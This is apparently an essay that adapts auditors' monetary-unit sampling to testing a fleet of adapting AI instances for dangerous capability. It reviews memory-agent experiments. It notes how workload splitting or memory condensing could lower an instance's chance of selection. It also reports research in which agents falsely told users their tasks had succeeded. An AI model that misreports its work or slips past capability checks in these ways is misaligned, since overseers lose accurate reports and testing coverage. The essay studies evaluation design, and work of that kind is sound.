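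Dworin and Grimlund (1984) instead approximated the distribution of the average taint with a gamma distribution, a flexible skewed curve. Their moment bound was about as tight as the multinomial bound in simulations and much easier to compute. Horgan reports that the large firm Arthur Andersen adopted it in place of the Stringer bound.

Other bounds are Bayesian: the auditor states which error patterns seem likely, then updates that judgment with the sample. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* works through a version by Cox and Snell. The auditor starts from an expected error rate of 10 percent of dollars and an expected taint of 0.40, with stated uncertainty around both. After a sample of 100 with no errors, the upper limit on error is 1.18 percent of the ledger, or about $11,800 in a million-dollar ledger. The Stringer bound for the same sample is about $29,500.

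Since both bounds use the same clean sample, the saving comes from the auditor's assumptions. Those may be reasonable for a client with a long record of small mistakes, but they seem much less reasonable where the auditor suspects invented customers, whose bills have a taint of 1. Neter and Godfrey (1985) found cautious starting assumptions that worked across their test ledgers, but the results were still sensitive to those assumptions even with samples of 500.

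Berger and colleagues wanted a bound that needs no such assumptions. Their method, empirical likelihood, starts by giving the sampled entries equal weights. For each candidate total, it finds how far the weights would have to shift for the sample to match that total. The upper bound is the largest total that requires only a plausible shift, with the limit taken from a standard statistical table. A few large errors in the sample extend the upper side of the range, as they should. The method also allows negative taints, so it can handle understatements.

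In the ledgers where the Stringer bound's ratio was 3.89, the new bound's ratio was 1.20, with 98 percent coverage. This is a large gain, but the new bound cannot be calculated when a sample contains no errors. Such samples are ordinary in auditing, and auditors still need a bound for them. About 13 percent of the samples in that test had no errors, and Berger and colleagues left them out when computing coverage.

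Wholly fictitious entries also make the new bound less reliable. When 2 percent of entries were wrong and a tenth of those had a taint of 1, the new bound's coverage was only 86 percent with samples of 100. The Stringer bound never failed in the same test. With samples of 500, the new bound's coverage rose to about 97 percent. The new bound therefore looks most useful for larger samples in which the auditor has already found several errors, and for ledgers where understatements make the Stringer bound unreliable.

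Swinamer compared a range of these methods on simulated ledgers and on versions of Neter and Loebbecke's four ledgers, and concluded that no single method was best. A Bayesian version of the multinomial approach was the most reliable across different ledgers, while other Bayesian bounds were tighter for particular kinds of ledger. The way the auditor selects dollars mattered less. In Horgan's simulations, the bounds had the same reliability and average width whether dollars were selected by fixed steps, cells, sieve sampling or unrestricted draws. In ledgers with large items, the bounds varied less from sample to sample under the first three methods than under unrestricted draws.

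Changing the formula does not remove the limits of a small sample. National Academies Press' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises a study by Duke, Neter and Leitch (1982) of eight statistical tests on four ledgers. They found that no test was best throughout, and concluded that decisions based on 100 observations tend to carry high sampling risks for the auditor.

### Which entries are wrong in real audits

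Johnson, Leitch and Neter (1981) studied 55 receivables audits and 26 inventory audits and found more errors among larger entries. The median error rate was 2.4 percent of entries in receivables and 15.4 percent in inventory. A quarter of the receivables audits had error rates of 0.4 percent or less, and a quarter had 8.9 percent or more. Receivables errors were mostly overstatements, while inventory errors were split about evenly between overstatements and understatements.

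The same researchers later recalculated the rates by the dollar. The median was 4.0 percent of dollars for receivables and 18.6 percent for inventory. Together with the rates by entry, these figures give a rough measure of how well size predicts error. The share of dollars in faulty entries equals the share of entries that are faulty times the ratio of the average faulty entry's size to the average entry's size. In a receivables audit with both median rates, that ratio would be about 1.7. A hundred selections by the dollar would hit about four faulty entries on average, compared with between two and three for a hundred selections by entry. In an inventory audit with both median rates, selecting by the dollar would hit only about a fifth more faulty entries than selecting by entry.

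An entry's size helped the auditor find errors but not predict how large they would be. Johnson, Leitch and Neter found no relation between an entry's book value and its average error amount. If bills of $1,000 and $10,000 are both wrong by about $100, the taint is 0.1 for the small bill and 0.01 for the large one. Taints did tend to be smaller for larger entries, and most were close to zero. Many receivables ledgers also had a cluster of taints at exactly 1, which could happen when a customer had paid in full but the company had not recorded the payment.

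Drawing by the dollar estimates total error precisely only if errors are roughly proportional to book value, and on this evidence they are not. Larger entries are more likely to contain errors, and their error amounts vary more, so there is a case for selecting them more often. But there is no particular reason in these data to make the chance of selection proportional to book value.

These rates are probably too high for audits in general, because the accounting firm had picked audits with many errors. According to the National Academies Press bibliography, a practising auditor who commented on an earlier analysis of the same firm's data said the database may also reflect the firm's own audit objectives. It is hard to say how this affects the link between size and error. The same link might hold in cleaner ledgers, but those contain too few errors to check.

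Evidence from other firms is mixed, especially on the direction of errors. Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985) studied data from a second firm, covering both purchases and accounts payable, the amounts that a company owes. They found that errors in both tended to be understatements, which drawing by recorded value is badly suited to catch. They also counted some errors that did not change any recorded amount, so their error rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

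Even in receivables, overstatement is less dominant than the method's design suggests. *Monetary-unit sampling* (Horgan, 1994) compares the available databases. Overstatements made up 72 percent of receivables errors in the data of Ham and colleagues, 66 percent in a 1986 study of 260 audits by Arthur Andersen, and 59 percent in a 1982 collection from two British firms. The Arthur Andersen audits had an average receivables error rate of 2.36 percent. The quartiles in the study by Johnson, Leitch and Neter imply an average of at least 2.9 percent, which fits the suspicion that their audits had unusually many errors.

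### Two ledgers that disagree about size

Horgan's 1994 study also added field data from two Irish public-sector bodies. One was a scientific consultancy with 3,725 customer balances, most of them small, and the other was an industrial support agency with 662, many of them large. Auditors divided each ledger into bands by book value, checked every balance in the top band, and sampled from the rest. They found sixteen errors in each ledger, all overstatements.

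The table gives the results in Irish pounds. The last column shows the errors found in each band, scaled up to the whole band.

| Ledger and book value | Wrong / checked | Average taint | Share of money | Share of estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, under £500 | 3 / 80 | 1.00 | 13% | 11% |
| Consultancy, £500–5,000 | 9 / 100 | 0.50 | 41% | 86% |
| Consultancy, £5,000–30,000 | 3 / 20 | 0.01 | 27% | 2% |
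| Consultancy, over £30,000 | 1 / 13 | 0.003 | 19% | 0.1% |
| Agency, under £500 | 2 / 35 | 1.00 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Agency, £500–5,000 | 8 / 60 | 0.99 | 5% | 20% |
| Agency, £5,000–30,000 | 2 / 60 | 0.67 | 21% | 7% |
| Agency, £30,000–60,000 | 1 / 25 | 0.99 | 17% | 16% |
| Agency, £60,000–100,000 | 3 / 20 | 0.89 | 19% | 56% |
| Agency, over £100,000 | 0 / 17 | none | 38% | 0% |

In the consultancy's ledger, the error rate rose with size up to £30,000, much as Johnson, Leitch and Neter would predict. But the errors in large balances were trivial. Balances above £5,000 held 46 percent of the money and only about 2 percent of the estimated error. An auditor sampling by the pound would have made nearly half of the selections from them.

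At the agency, the error rate showed no clear trend with balance size, but the average error grew from about £200 in the smallest band to about £59,000 in the second-highest. Balances above £30,000 held 74 percent of the money and 72 percent of the estimated error, so sampling by the pound would have divided the work very well between large and small balances. But the seventeen largest balances, which held 38 percent of the money, were all correct.

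Each ledger had only sixteen errors, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Moving one £59,000 error to another band would change the agency's figures a lot. But the two ledgers came from similar public bodies, and an auditor who expected one to follow the other's pattern would have been misled. Horgan reports that Neter and Loebbecke had found a third pattern, in which large and small entries were wrong equally often and the amount of the error tended to rise with book value.

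Berger and colleagues show how much an auditor gains when size predicts error. In one set of simulations, they put errors only in the largest entries, as might happen with fraud. By their formula for book values, the largest 2 percent of entries would hold about a fifth of the money. If those were the wrong entries, a sample of 100 drawn by the dollar would hit around twenty of them, compared with two if every entry were equally likely to be drawn. Even the ordinary normal bound then had 93 percent coverage, and the Stringer bound's ratio fell from 3.89 to 1.57. If the errors had been in the smallest entries, drawing by the dollar would have hit almost none of them.

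In auditing, an entry's size is a modest predictor of whether it is wrong and an inconsistent predictor of how wrong it is. Auditors can accept this because the limit they calculate from a clean sample relies on each overstatement being no larger than the entry's book value, rather than on a relationship between size and error.

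## Which properties of a fleet the method can estimate

Adaptation volume limits some quantities in an AI instance, though not capability, the way book value limits an overstatement. For those quantities, testers can use the auditor's reasoning without first finding out whether volume predicts capability.

### Checking the audit conditions

Monetary-unit sampling (MUS) requires that every item have a known size that limits its possible error, that the quantity being estimated be a sum, and that the error of concern be overstatement.

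Adaptation volume mostly meets the requirement of a known size, because an operator can usually count each instance's interactions before testing. Unlike a bill being audited, however, an instance goes on adapting, and the test itself may add to its memory. Testers would therefore have to take all the counts on one date and test copies saved on that date.

The cap is a bigger problem. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) generally wants auditors to use classical variables sampling, which doesn't need the cap, if they expect an item's understatement to exceed its recorded amount. An instance with only ten interactions might have saved a working program that a user pasted in for a kind of task the base model fails, raising its score on such tasks from 20 to 60 percent. Another instance may have spent 5,000 interactions answering questions about delivery times and still score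 20 percent. Nobody has a rule for the most that ten interactions can add to a score, so clean tests of heavily used instances put no limit on what a lightly used one can do.

Capability scores also don't add up as money does, so the sum of the scores in a fleet doesn't measure the fleet's capability. Two instances that each solve 40 of 100 test tasks are not equivalent to one that solves 80. They may solve the same 40, in which case using both gains nothing. Even if they solve different tasks, someone would have to send each task to the instance that can solve it.

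If testers draw instances in proportion to their number of interactions and average the scores, they estimate the expected score of the instance behind a random interaction. But fleets with the same average can differ in ways that matter a lot for a safety test. For example, every instance in one fleet might score 40 percent, while in another, half the interactions go to instances scoring 10 percent and half to instances scoring 70 percent.

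Overstating a bill makes it more likely to be selected, but becoming dangerous doesn't raise an instance's interaction count.

Most of these difficulties go away if testers count interactions instead of points. An instance cannot have more harmful interactions than total interactions, so the harmful fraction lies between 0 and 1, like a taint. Harmful interactions also add up across the fleet. Interaction volume can therefore serve as book value when the target is a count of interactions.

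### Four different targets

Suppose testers have set a capability threshold in advance and can tell whether an instance exceeds it. Let C be the number of interactions an instance has had. Let Y be 1 if the instance exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let h be the chance that one of its interactions does harm. Testers might want to know any of the following.

| Target | Calculation |
|---|---|
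| Interaction-weighted share | sum of C × Y, divided by the sum of C |
| Expected number of harmful events | sum of C × h |
| Instance share | sum of Y, divided by the number of instances |
| Highest capability | the largest score of any instance |

The interaction-weighted share and the expected number of harmful events are sums over interactions. The instance share counts each instance once, however much people use it. The highest capability is a maximum rather than a sum, and it can depend on a single instance.

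Companies that host user content have already faced a similar choice of target. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. The formula is the interaction-weighted share, with posts in place of instances and views in place of interactions. Pinterest counts views because one post may get many and another none.

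In *Prevalence metric*, Meta explains that it uses views for the same reason, assuming that the harm from violating content is proportional to how often people view it. For fake accounts, Meta instead estimates the percentage of monthly active accounts that are fake, because it assumes that harm is proportional to the number of such accounts, even if people never come across them. AI testers would also have to choose between these two kinds of target, based on how they think harm arises, before choosing a sampling plan.

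The weights also have to match the property being estimated. If testers draw instances in proportion to stored memory tokens, the plain average of Y estimates the share of tokens held by over-threshold instances, which is hard to interpret. They could correct for each instance's chance of selection, but this usually makes the estimate less precise.

### An invented fleet

Suppose a fleet has 11,100 instances and has handled one million interactions. The heavily used instances exceed the threshold more often than the others.

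| Use | Instances | Interactions each | Share of interactions | Over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | 5,000 | 50% | 10 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 20 |
| Light | 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 100 |

There are 130 over-threshold instances, so the instance share is 130/11,100, or 1.17 percent. The interaction-weighted share is

(10 × 5,000 + 20 × 400 + 100 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 5.9 percent.

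Receivables audits show a similar gap between error rates by entry and by dollar. Both figures for the fleet are correct, but if a developer published only one, readers' impressions could differ considerably depending on which one it was.

The testers can make at most 60 draws, and the same instance may be drawn more than once. They can draw instances in proportion to their interactions (probability-proportional-to-size, or PPS, sampling) or give every instance the same chance. The heavy over-threshold instances handle 5 percent of interactions, so one PPS draw misses them all with probability 0.95, and 60 draws do so with probability 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent. Repeating this calculation for each group and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of drawing at least one of its over-threshold instances.

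| Use | PPS sampling | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 95% | 5.3% |
| Moderate | 38% | 10% |
| Light | 5.8% | 42% |

With PPS sampling, about half of the draws go to the 100 heavily used instances. Only about six go to the 10,000 lightly used ones, which include most of the instances that exceed the threshold.

PPS sampling has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one over-threshold instance of any kind, compared with 51 percent for uniform sampling. This advantage comes from how the fleet was set up. If the over-threshold rate were the same in all three groups, both designs would have a 51 percent chance. If all 130 over-threshold instances were light ones, the chance would fall to 7.5 percent for PPS sampling and stay at 51 percent for uniform sampling. Testers who mainly want to find examples therefore need to know whether volume predicts capability.

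For estimating a total, precision matters more than the chance of finding an over-threshold instance. The standard errors below come from the variance formula that auditors use for unequal selection chances. For the harmful events, suppose that over-threshold instances do harm once per 1,000 interactions on average, that the others never do, and that testers can measure these rates exactly.

| Target | True value | Standard error, PPS | Standard error, uniform |
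|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-weighted share | 5.9% | 3.0 points | 21.6 points |
| Expected harmful events | 59 | 30 | 216 |
| Over-threshold instances | 130 | 409 | 154 |

PPS sampling does about seven times better on the sums over interactions and more than twice as badly on the count of instances.

Under uniform sampling, each draw of a heavy over-threshold instance adds 92.5 percentage points to the estimated interaction-weighted share. About 95 percent of samples contain no such draw, and their estimates are mostly far too low. A sample with two such draws gives an estimate of at least 185 percent, although a share cannot exceed 100 percent.

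PPS sampling has the same problem when estimating the number of over-threshold instances. Drawing a light over-threshold instance adds 1,667 to the estimate, because each draw had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of selecting it. About 94 percent of samples contain no light over-threshold instances. A heavy one adds only about 3, so a sample with three heavy over-threshold instances and no light ones gives an estimate of 10 when the true count is 130.

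Uniform sampling also estimates the count poorly. Its standard error of 154 is larger than the count itself, and testers would need about 1,600 draws to reduce the standard error to 30. Testers who care about both interactions and instances could split their draws between the two designs, but each estimate would be less precise.

### What 60 clean draws rule out

Suppose the testers make 60 PPS draws and find no over-threshold instance. The exact first term of the Stringer bound, as *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* gives it, is then 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.87 percent, so the testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that over-threshold instances handle at most that share of interactions.

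In this fleet that is about 48,700 interactions. If all of them belonged to light instances with ten interactions each, about 4,870 instances, or 44 percent of the fleet, could be over the threshold. The clean sample would therefore provide almost no evidence about the typical instance, even though it is sound evidence about interactions.

Sixty clean uniform draws limit the share of faulty instances to 4.87 percent, or 540 instances. Those 540 could still handle 68 percent of interactions if they included all 100 heavy instances and 440 moderate ones.

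A clean sample also gives testers a loose upper limit on the number of harmful events. If every interaction with an over-threshold instance could do harm, the limit would be about 48,700 events. If testers had good evidence that over-threshold instances do harm at most once per 1,000 interactions, and that the others never do, the limit would be about 49. They would have to get that evidence elsewhere, because 60 clean draws provide no information about how over-threshold instances behave.

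Establishing a small upper limit requires a large sample. For violations that people rarely see, Meta reports only an upper limit, such as 0.04 percent of views. Establishing that limit at 95 percent confidence would take a random sample of about 7,500 draws with no violations. Reviewers may be able to check that many posts, but a developer is unlikely to run 7,500 thorough capability tests.

Testers can also misjudge the instances they draw. Dobi and colleagues face this problem because a language model labels their sampled posts, and they give a standard correction:

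true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a capability test detects 90 percent of over-threshold instances and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. In the invented fleet, testers would measure about 7.2 percent on average, and correcting for these error rates gives 5.9 percent. The danger with a clean sample is that the test missed over-threshold instances. If it detects only half of them, 60 clean draws limit the interaction-weighted share to 9.7 percent, twice the earlier figure. Dobi and colleagues estimate such error rates by checking labels against expert judgments. This would be harder for AI capabilities, because a tester who fails to get a result from an instance may not know whether a better attempt would have succeeded.

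Looking for clean samples stops being useful when testers expect many errors. GAO's auditors use MUS when they expect errors in 10 percent or fewer of the sampling units, switch to classical variables sampling above 30 percent, and use judgment in between. GAO says this choice affects the efficiency of the sample and not its effectiveness. If testers expected a third of interactions to go to over-threshold instances, they should plan to estimate that share rather than plan for a clean sample.

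### Why the highest capability stays out of reach

The highest score in a sample cannot exceed the highest score in the fleet, and it may be far below it. Suppose one light instance is much more capable than all the others. Sixty PPS draws would include it with probability 0.06 percent, and 60 uniform draws with probability 0.54 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of including that instance through uniform sampling, testers would have to test about 95 percent of the fleet.

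The testers can't fix this by dividing each score by the instance's chance of selection. That correction works for sums, where one observed item can stand for others like it. If an instance with a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection scores 60 percent, the testers can't conclude that some other instance scores higher.

The testers can get a percentile. If the best of 60 PPS draws scores 62 percent, they can be 95 percent confident that instances scoring above 62 percent handle at most 4.87 percent of interactions. The reasoning is the same as for a clean sample, with the threshold set at the best observed score. This bound may be quite useful for describing ordinary service, but because it covers only about 95 percent of interactions, it doesn't address the worry that a single instance can do something no instance should be able to do.

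### Basu's elephants

Basu (1971) warned about badly matched selection chances in *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants to ship 50 elephants and needs a rough estimate of their total weight. Weighing an elephant is difficult, so the owner wants to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

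The circus statistician objects to the owner's plan because it involves no random selection. They agree to give Sambo a 99 in 100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a 1 in 4,900 chance. Sambo is selected, but the statistician insists on using the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observed value by its chance of being in the sample. The estimated weight of the whole herd is then 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the big elephant Jumbo had been selected, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

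Suppose every elephant weighs four tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is about 4 tonnes 99 percent of the time and 19,600 tonnes the rest. These average to exactly 200, so the estimator is unbiased. But as *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out, every possible sample gives an estimate far from the true total.

The PPS estimate of over-threshold instances behaves much like this. It is right on average because an occasional estimate above 1,600 balances large underestimates in most samples. Like Jumbo, the light instances have a tiny chance of being selected but count fully toward the total.

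Basu meant the story to challenge the practice of basing estimates on selection chances, and the statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that it destroyed that approach. Rao, in *Interplay Between Sample Survey Theory and Practice*, considers that conclusion unfortunate and answers that the estimator's originators had stated the conditions for using it properly and that Basu had constructed a bad design. The owner had a list of every elephant's earlier weight, and a good design would have set the selection chances from that list. Einbeck, Augustin and Singer, in *Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants*, agree that the chances in the story are far from optimal.

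In Rao's own example, which is closer to the fleet, a survey selects farms in proportion to their area and then counts poultry. A small farm may have many hens, and if the number of hens is unrelated to area, dividing each farm's count by its chance of selection gives a very inefficient estimate. Rao also describes a result by Godambe on when weighting by size is the best unbiased method. The target has to be proportional to size on average, and its scatter around that average has to grow in proportion to size too. The number of interactions with over-threshold instances may come somewhat close to meeting these conditions, but the number of over-threshold instances clearly doesn't, since each one counts as 1 whatever its volume.

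Rao mentions two alternative formulas that might give better estimates from the PPS sample. One, from Hájek, also estimates the number of items from the sample and uses the known number to correct the result. It works well for the circus, where it multiplies the weight of whichever elephant is drawn by 50, as the owner wanted. In the invented fleet it hardly helps, because the testers see so few light instances and a different formula doesn't give them more. The usual approximation gives a standard error of about 407 instances, compared with 409 before.

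The other alternative is to ignore the selection chances, which Rao proposed in 1966 for targets that have little to do with size. In this fleet, high-volume instances tend to be more capable, so over-threshold instances are overrepresented in the draws. Applying their share of the draws to all 11,100 instances gives an average estimate of 655, five times the true count. Testers could safely ignore the selection chances only if they already knew that volume and capability were unrelated, and then they'd have little reason to use volume to find capable instances.

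### The lightly used but highly capable instance

A highly capable but lightly used instance is like the $10,000 bill recorded at $100. Its interaction count is accurate, but testers who sample by that count are very unlikely to select the instance that matters most.

Such an instance could arise in ordinary ways. An operator might save the skill library of an instance with 5,000 interactions and load it into a new copy, whose interaction count starts at zero. The copy could be nearly as capable as the original but have almost no chance of being selected. Or a customer might train an adapter on a few excellent examples and use it only for difficult jobs.

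Auditors deal with understatement by sampling a different list, such as later payments, where an unrecorded debt may appear as a large item. AI testers could likewise look for a list on which the instances that worry them would be large, such as saved programs or imported memories. When auditors have no amounts for individual items, as with a shipping log that lists deliveries without values, one approach GAO describes is to select entries at random or at regular intervals, with a sample at least 25 percent larger than MUS would need. GAO calls the 25 percent a rough estimate, but it suggests that auditors expect to need a larger sample when they cannot select by size.

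The worry about lightly used instances has less force if harm grows with use, because an instance that hardly anyone uses then does hardly any harm. In that case, interaction weighting is right. In the invented fleet, the 100 light over-threshold instances handle 1,000 of the 59,000 interactions with over-threshold instances. If the chance and severity of harm are the same in each of these interactions, the light instances account for 1.7 percent of the expected harm. A tester who spent most of the budget looking for them would neglect the heavy instances, which account for 85 percent.

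I find no obvious flaw in this for harms such as faulty code or bad medical advice.

 
Each additional user who receives the bad advice adds to the damage, much as each additional view does in Meta's account of violating content.

The reply is weaker when one interaction can do enormous damage. Volume limits how many harmful interactions an instance can have had, but not how much harm each one can do. If an over-threshold instance could help a single user carry out a serious attack, ten interactions would be enough. The expected number of harmful events would still be small, but that number counts the attack the same as a wrong delivery date. Testers worried about such attacks need to test instances with few interactions, even though those instances add little to the interaction-weighted share.

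Adaptation volume counts past interactions, but testers want to prevent future harm. An instance with ten interactions today may have 5,000 by next month if a company moves its customer service onto it. Weighting by interactions is therefore right only if testers use a reasonable forecast of future use or resample often enough to notice such changes.

### Splitting a bill and splitting a workload

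Sampling money also prevents a company from changing its exposure by splitting or combining invoices. *Audit sampling*, an article from the accountants' professional body ACCA, explains that a $50 balance contains 50 sampling units. A $10,000 invoice therefore contains 10,000 units, as do ten $1,000 invoices together, so a random dollar is as likely to come from the ten as from the one. If auditors sampled invoices uniformly instead, splitting the $10,000 invoice would make a draw about ten times as likely to select some part of it. Splitting doesn't change the total error either. If $2,000 of the original invoice was false, the ten smaller ones are overstated by $2,000 in total.

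Suppose an operator divides the work of one instance with 5,000 interactions among 500 new instances with ten each. In the invented fleet, a PPS draw still has a 0.5 percent chance of landing in that workload, but it would now select an instance with only ten interactions. The original instance could combine a method from its first week with a correction from its third month, and none of the new instances has enough experience to do this. If the original was over the threshold and none of the new instances is, the split removes one over-threshold instance and lowers the interaction-weighted share of over-threshold instances by half a percentage point.

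The split could also put all 500 instances over the threshold if the operator gives each of them access to the original's memory. The interaction-weighted share would then stay the same, while the count of over-threshold instances would rise by 499. An auditor can treat the division of a debt into invoices as bookkeeping, but an operator who divides a workload also decides what each instance learns from. Testers would therefore need to draw a new sample after such a reorganisation, even if the total number of interactions hadn't changed.

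## Experiments on whether more memory makes an agent more capable

In the invented fleet, heavily used instances exceeded the threshold more often than lightly used ones only because the example was set up that way. To test whether real agents do the same, researchers can keep a model's weights fixed, let the agent store experience from more and more tasks, and measure its success on tasks it has not seen. Several groups have done roughly this since 2025. In some of their experiments success rose with experience, in others it levelled off or went up and down, and in one it fell.

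### Where success rises with experience

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, tested the memory system U-Mem with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. When the agent answers a practice question correctly, it stores a summary of its approach. When it fails, it gets a correct solution from a stronger model, compares that with its own attempt, and stores the lesson. Wu and colleagues then froze the memory and tested the agent on 500 new questions.

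The agent's accuracy rose from 37.8 percent with no practice questions to a peak of 52.4 percent with 1,000. Wu and colleagues say accuracy does not plateau, but there is some reason to doubt this because their main result, for which they list 2,000 practice questions, is also 52.4 percent. Either the second thousand questions did not improve accuracy or the main run did not use them.

Even if the curve rises all the way, accuracy is far from proportional to volume. An agent with 1,000 practice questions has a hundred times the adaptation volume of an agent with ten, so it would be a hundred times as likely to be selected, but its accuracy would be at most 1.4 times as high. Volume would still put such agents in roughly the right order, which helps testers looking for the most capable ones. But testers would not get the precision that auditors get when the quantity they are estimating is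 proportional to the size measure.

The agent also got a good deal of help from stronger models during practice. Its accuracy was 49.4 percent when it could consult only the cheapest of them, and 52.8 percent when it consulted the most expensive one after every failure. A deployed instance whose users seldom correct it might store just as much but learn less.

*FLEX* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) claims to have found a scaling law of experience, meaning that an agent's performance can be predicted from the amount of experience it has stored. The agent went through the training problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, five times, reflecting on its successes and failures and storing the lessons in a library.

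| | After the first pass | After the fifth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the library | 1,001 | 1,904 |
| Accuracy on the training problems | 81.2% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy on new problems | 81.3% | 83.3% |

Without a library, accuracy on new problems was 80.8 percent. As the library nearly doubled in size, the agent gained 13 points on problems it had already practised but only 2 points on new ones. Similarly, a heavily used instance in a fleet might get much better at its customer's recurring work but hardly better at the tasks in a developer's standard test.

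The scaling law is a hypothesis at best, because it rests on five points from one benchmark. Each pass also gave the agent another chance to revise old entries, so the effect of a larger library can't be separated from the effect of repetition. The library's growth slowed sharply, from 576 items added in the second pass to 64 in the fifth. A tester who counted practice problems would see five equal steps, even though the number of stored items barely changed at the end.

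Small memories can matter a lot, too. Cai and colleagues built another library from only 49 old competition problems and tested it on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 50.0 percent when working as an agent without the library and 63.3 percent with it. The difference is four problems, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it is much larger than the 2.5 points that the agent gained from 1,904 items on GSM8K. (The models and tests differ, so this is not a clean comparison.)

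Cai and colleagues also gave models libraries that other models had built. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 66.7 percent of the AIME problems with a library from DeepSeek-V3.1, slightly more than with its own. On a chemistry task that involved identifying starting materials that could produce a given molecule, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 percent with no library, 18 percent with its own and 23 percent with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results support the earlier worry that a copied skill library can make an instance more capable before anyone has used it.

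### Where the curve levels off or wavers

An agent with a large memory normally reads only a few entries before each task. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, varied this number from 0 to 10 in their memory system, ReMe. Success rose and then levelled off, and they report that reading more entries may reduce it because some are irrelevant. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the agent's score peaked at 52.4 percent when it retrieved three entries from each of its memory stores. It scored 50.2 percent with one entry from each, 50.8 percent with five and 48.8 percent with ten.

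These experiments vary how much the agent reads, but an instance can store a hundred times as much without reading any more. In that case, a new entry helps only if the agent retrieves it in place of a worse one, which may be why the gains from storage are irregular.

ReMe also gives direct evidence about storage. Cao and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on BFCL-V3, a benchmark of tasks that require calling software tools. The agent started with lessons from 50 tasks and, in some versions, added more as it worked. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each task.

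| What the agent stores | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% |
| The starting lessons only | 44.5% |
| The starting lessons, plus lessons from every new attempt | 40.8% |
| The starting lessons, plus lessons from successful attempts | 44.3% |
| The full system, which also retries failures and deletes unhelpful lessons | 45.2% |

The agent lost nearly all the benefit of having a memory when it stored a lesson from every attempt. Cao and colleagues suggest that one failed attempt often contains too little information to work out what went wrong, so the agent stores bad advice. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in U-Mem. When they stopped it from merging similar entries and deleting duplicates, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 49.2 percent, even though the agent had done the same practice and kept more of it.

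Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, set limits on the number of stored experiences. Their system, WorldMind, plans actions for a simulated household robot, such as heating an object and putting it on a counter. It predicts the result of each action and stores a rule when the prediction turns out wrong. It also stores a short procedure after each success. Before acting, it retrieves the two entries most similar to its current goal. These are the success rates with the model GPT-3.5-turbo:

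| Limit on stored experiences | All tasks | Basic tasks | Tasks that describe objects by appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% | 52% | 32% |
| 10 | 46.0% | 48% | 42% |
| 20 | 46.8% | 48% | 46% |
| 30 | 43.2% | 46% | 38% |
| 40 | 45.2% | 52% | 34% |
| 50 | 48.0% | 58% | 34% |

At a limit of 30, the agent did worse than with no memory. Ren and colleagues attribute this to "semantic crowding". Around that point, the repository had collected many entries from very similar tasks, which filled both retrieval slots and pushed out more general rules. When the agent could retrieve three entries instead of two, success at the same limit rose back to 46.8 percent.

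This explanation is plausible, but the dip may also be due to chance. The fall from 46.8 to 43.2 percent is nine tasks out of 250, which were split into five groups of 50. With 250 tasks, a single success rate near 45 percent has a standard error of about 3 points. The overall gain from no memory to a limit of 50 is also nine tasks, so it is no more certain than the dip. Ren and colleagues report the three-entry version only at the limit of 30, so a third entry might have helped at every limit.

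The last two columns are even noisier, since each task is worth two points. If their patterns are real, the relationship between memory size and performance depends on the kind of task. The agent with the largest memory was the best at basic tasks but was nearly back to its starting score on tasks that describe objects by appearance.

In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) started with a full memory and shrank it. They had the agent condense its past attempts into short lessons, then grouped lessons with similar meanings and kept only the most central one in each group. By changing the number of groups, they could test memories of many different sizes drawn from the same experience.

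Some intermediate-sized memories worked better than the full memory, but very small ones had lost essential lessons. As the memory grew, the lessons that the agent retrieved became steadily more similar to the task, even where success did not improve. Shen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between relevance and diversity. With a full memory, the agent may retrieve three versions of one lesson when three different lessons would have helped more.

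If deployed instances follow a curve like this, sampling in proportion to stored tokens would favour instances whose capability has already peaked and begun to decline. An operator could also make an instance more capable by condensing its memory, which would lower its chance of selection.

### How experience turns into a handicap

These experiments all test the agent in the same kind of environment it learned in. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment after the agent has learned. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting in a calendar service and lists the participants in a field named "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". The agent's updated tool description lists "guests", but its next request uses "attendees" again. The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and saves a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the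 user that the meeting is scheduled.

Xu and colleagues built two versions of a calendar, a task list and a mail client, which differed in one such detail at a time. Two groups of agents first completed a task on one version. One group then did a similar task on the same version, so its experience was still valid. The other group did the similar task on the other version, so its experience was out of date. A third group did only the final task. The table shows the success rates for six models. With complete documentation, the rates depended on what had changed and on where the agent could find out about it.

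| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what some values mean | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

The experienced agents failed because they stopped checking. At most 6 percent of them searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

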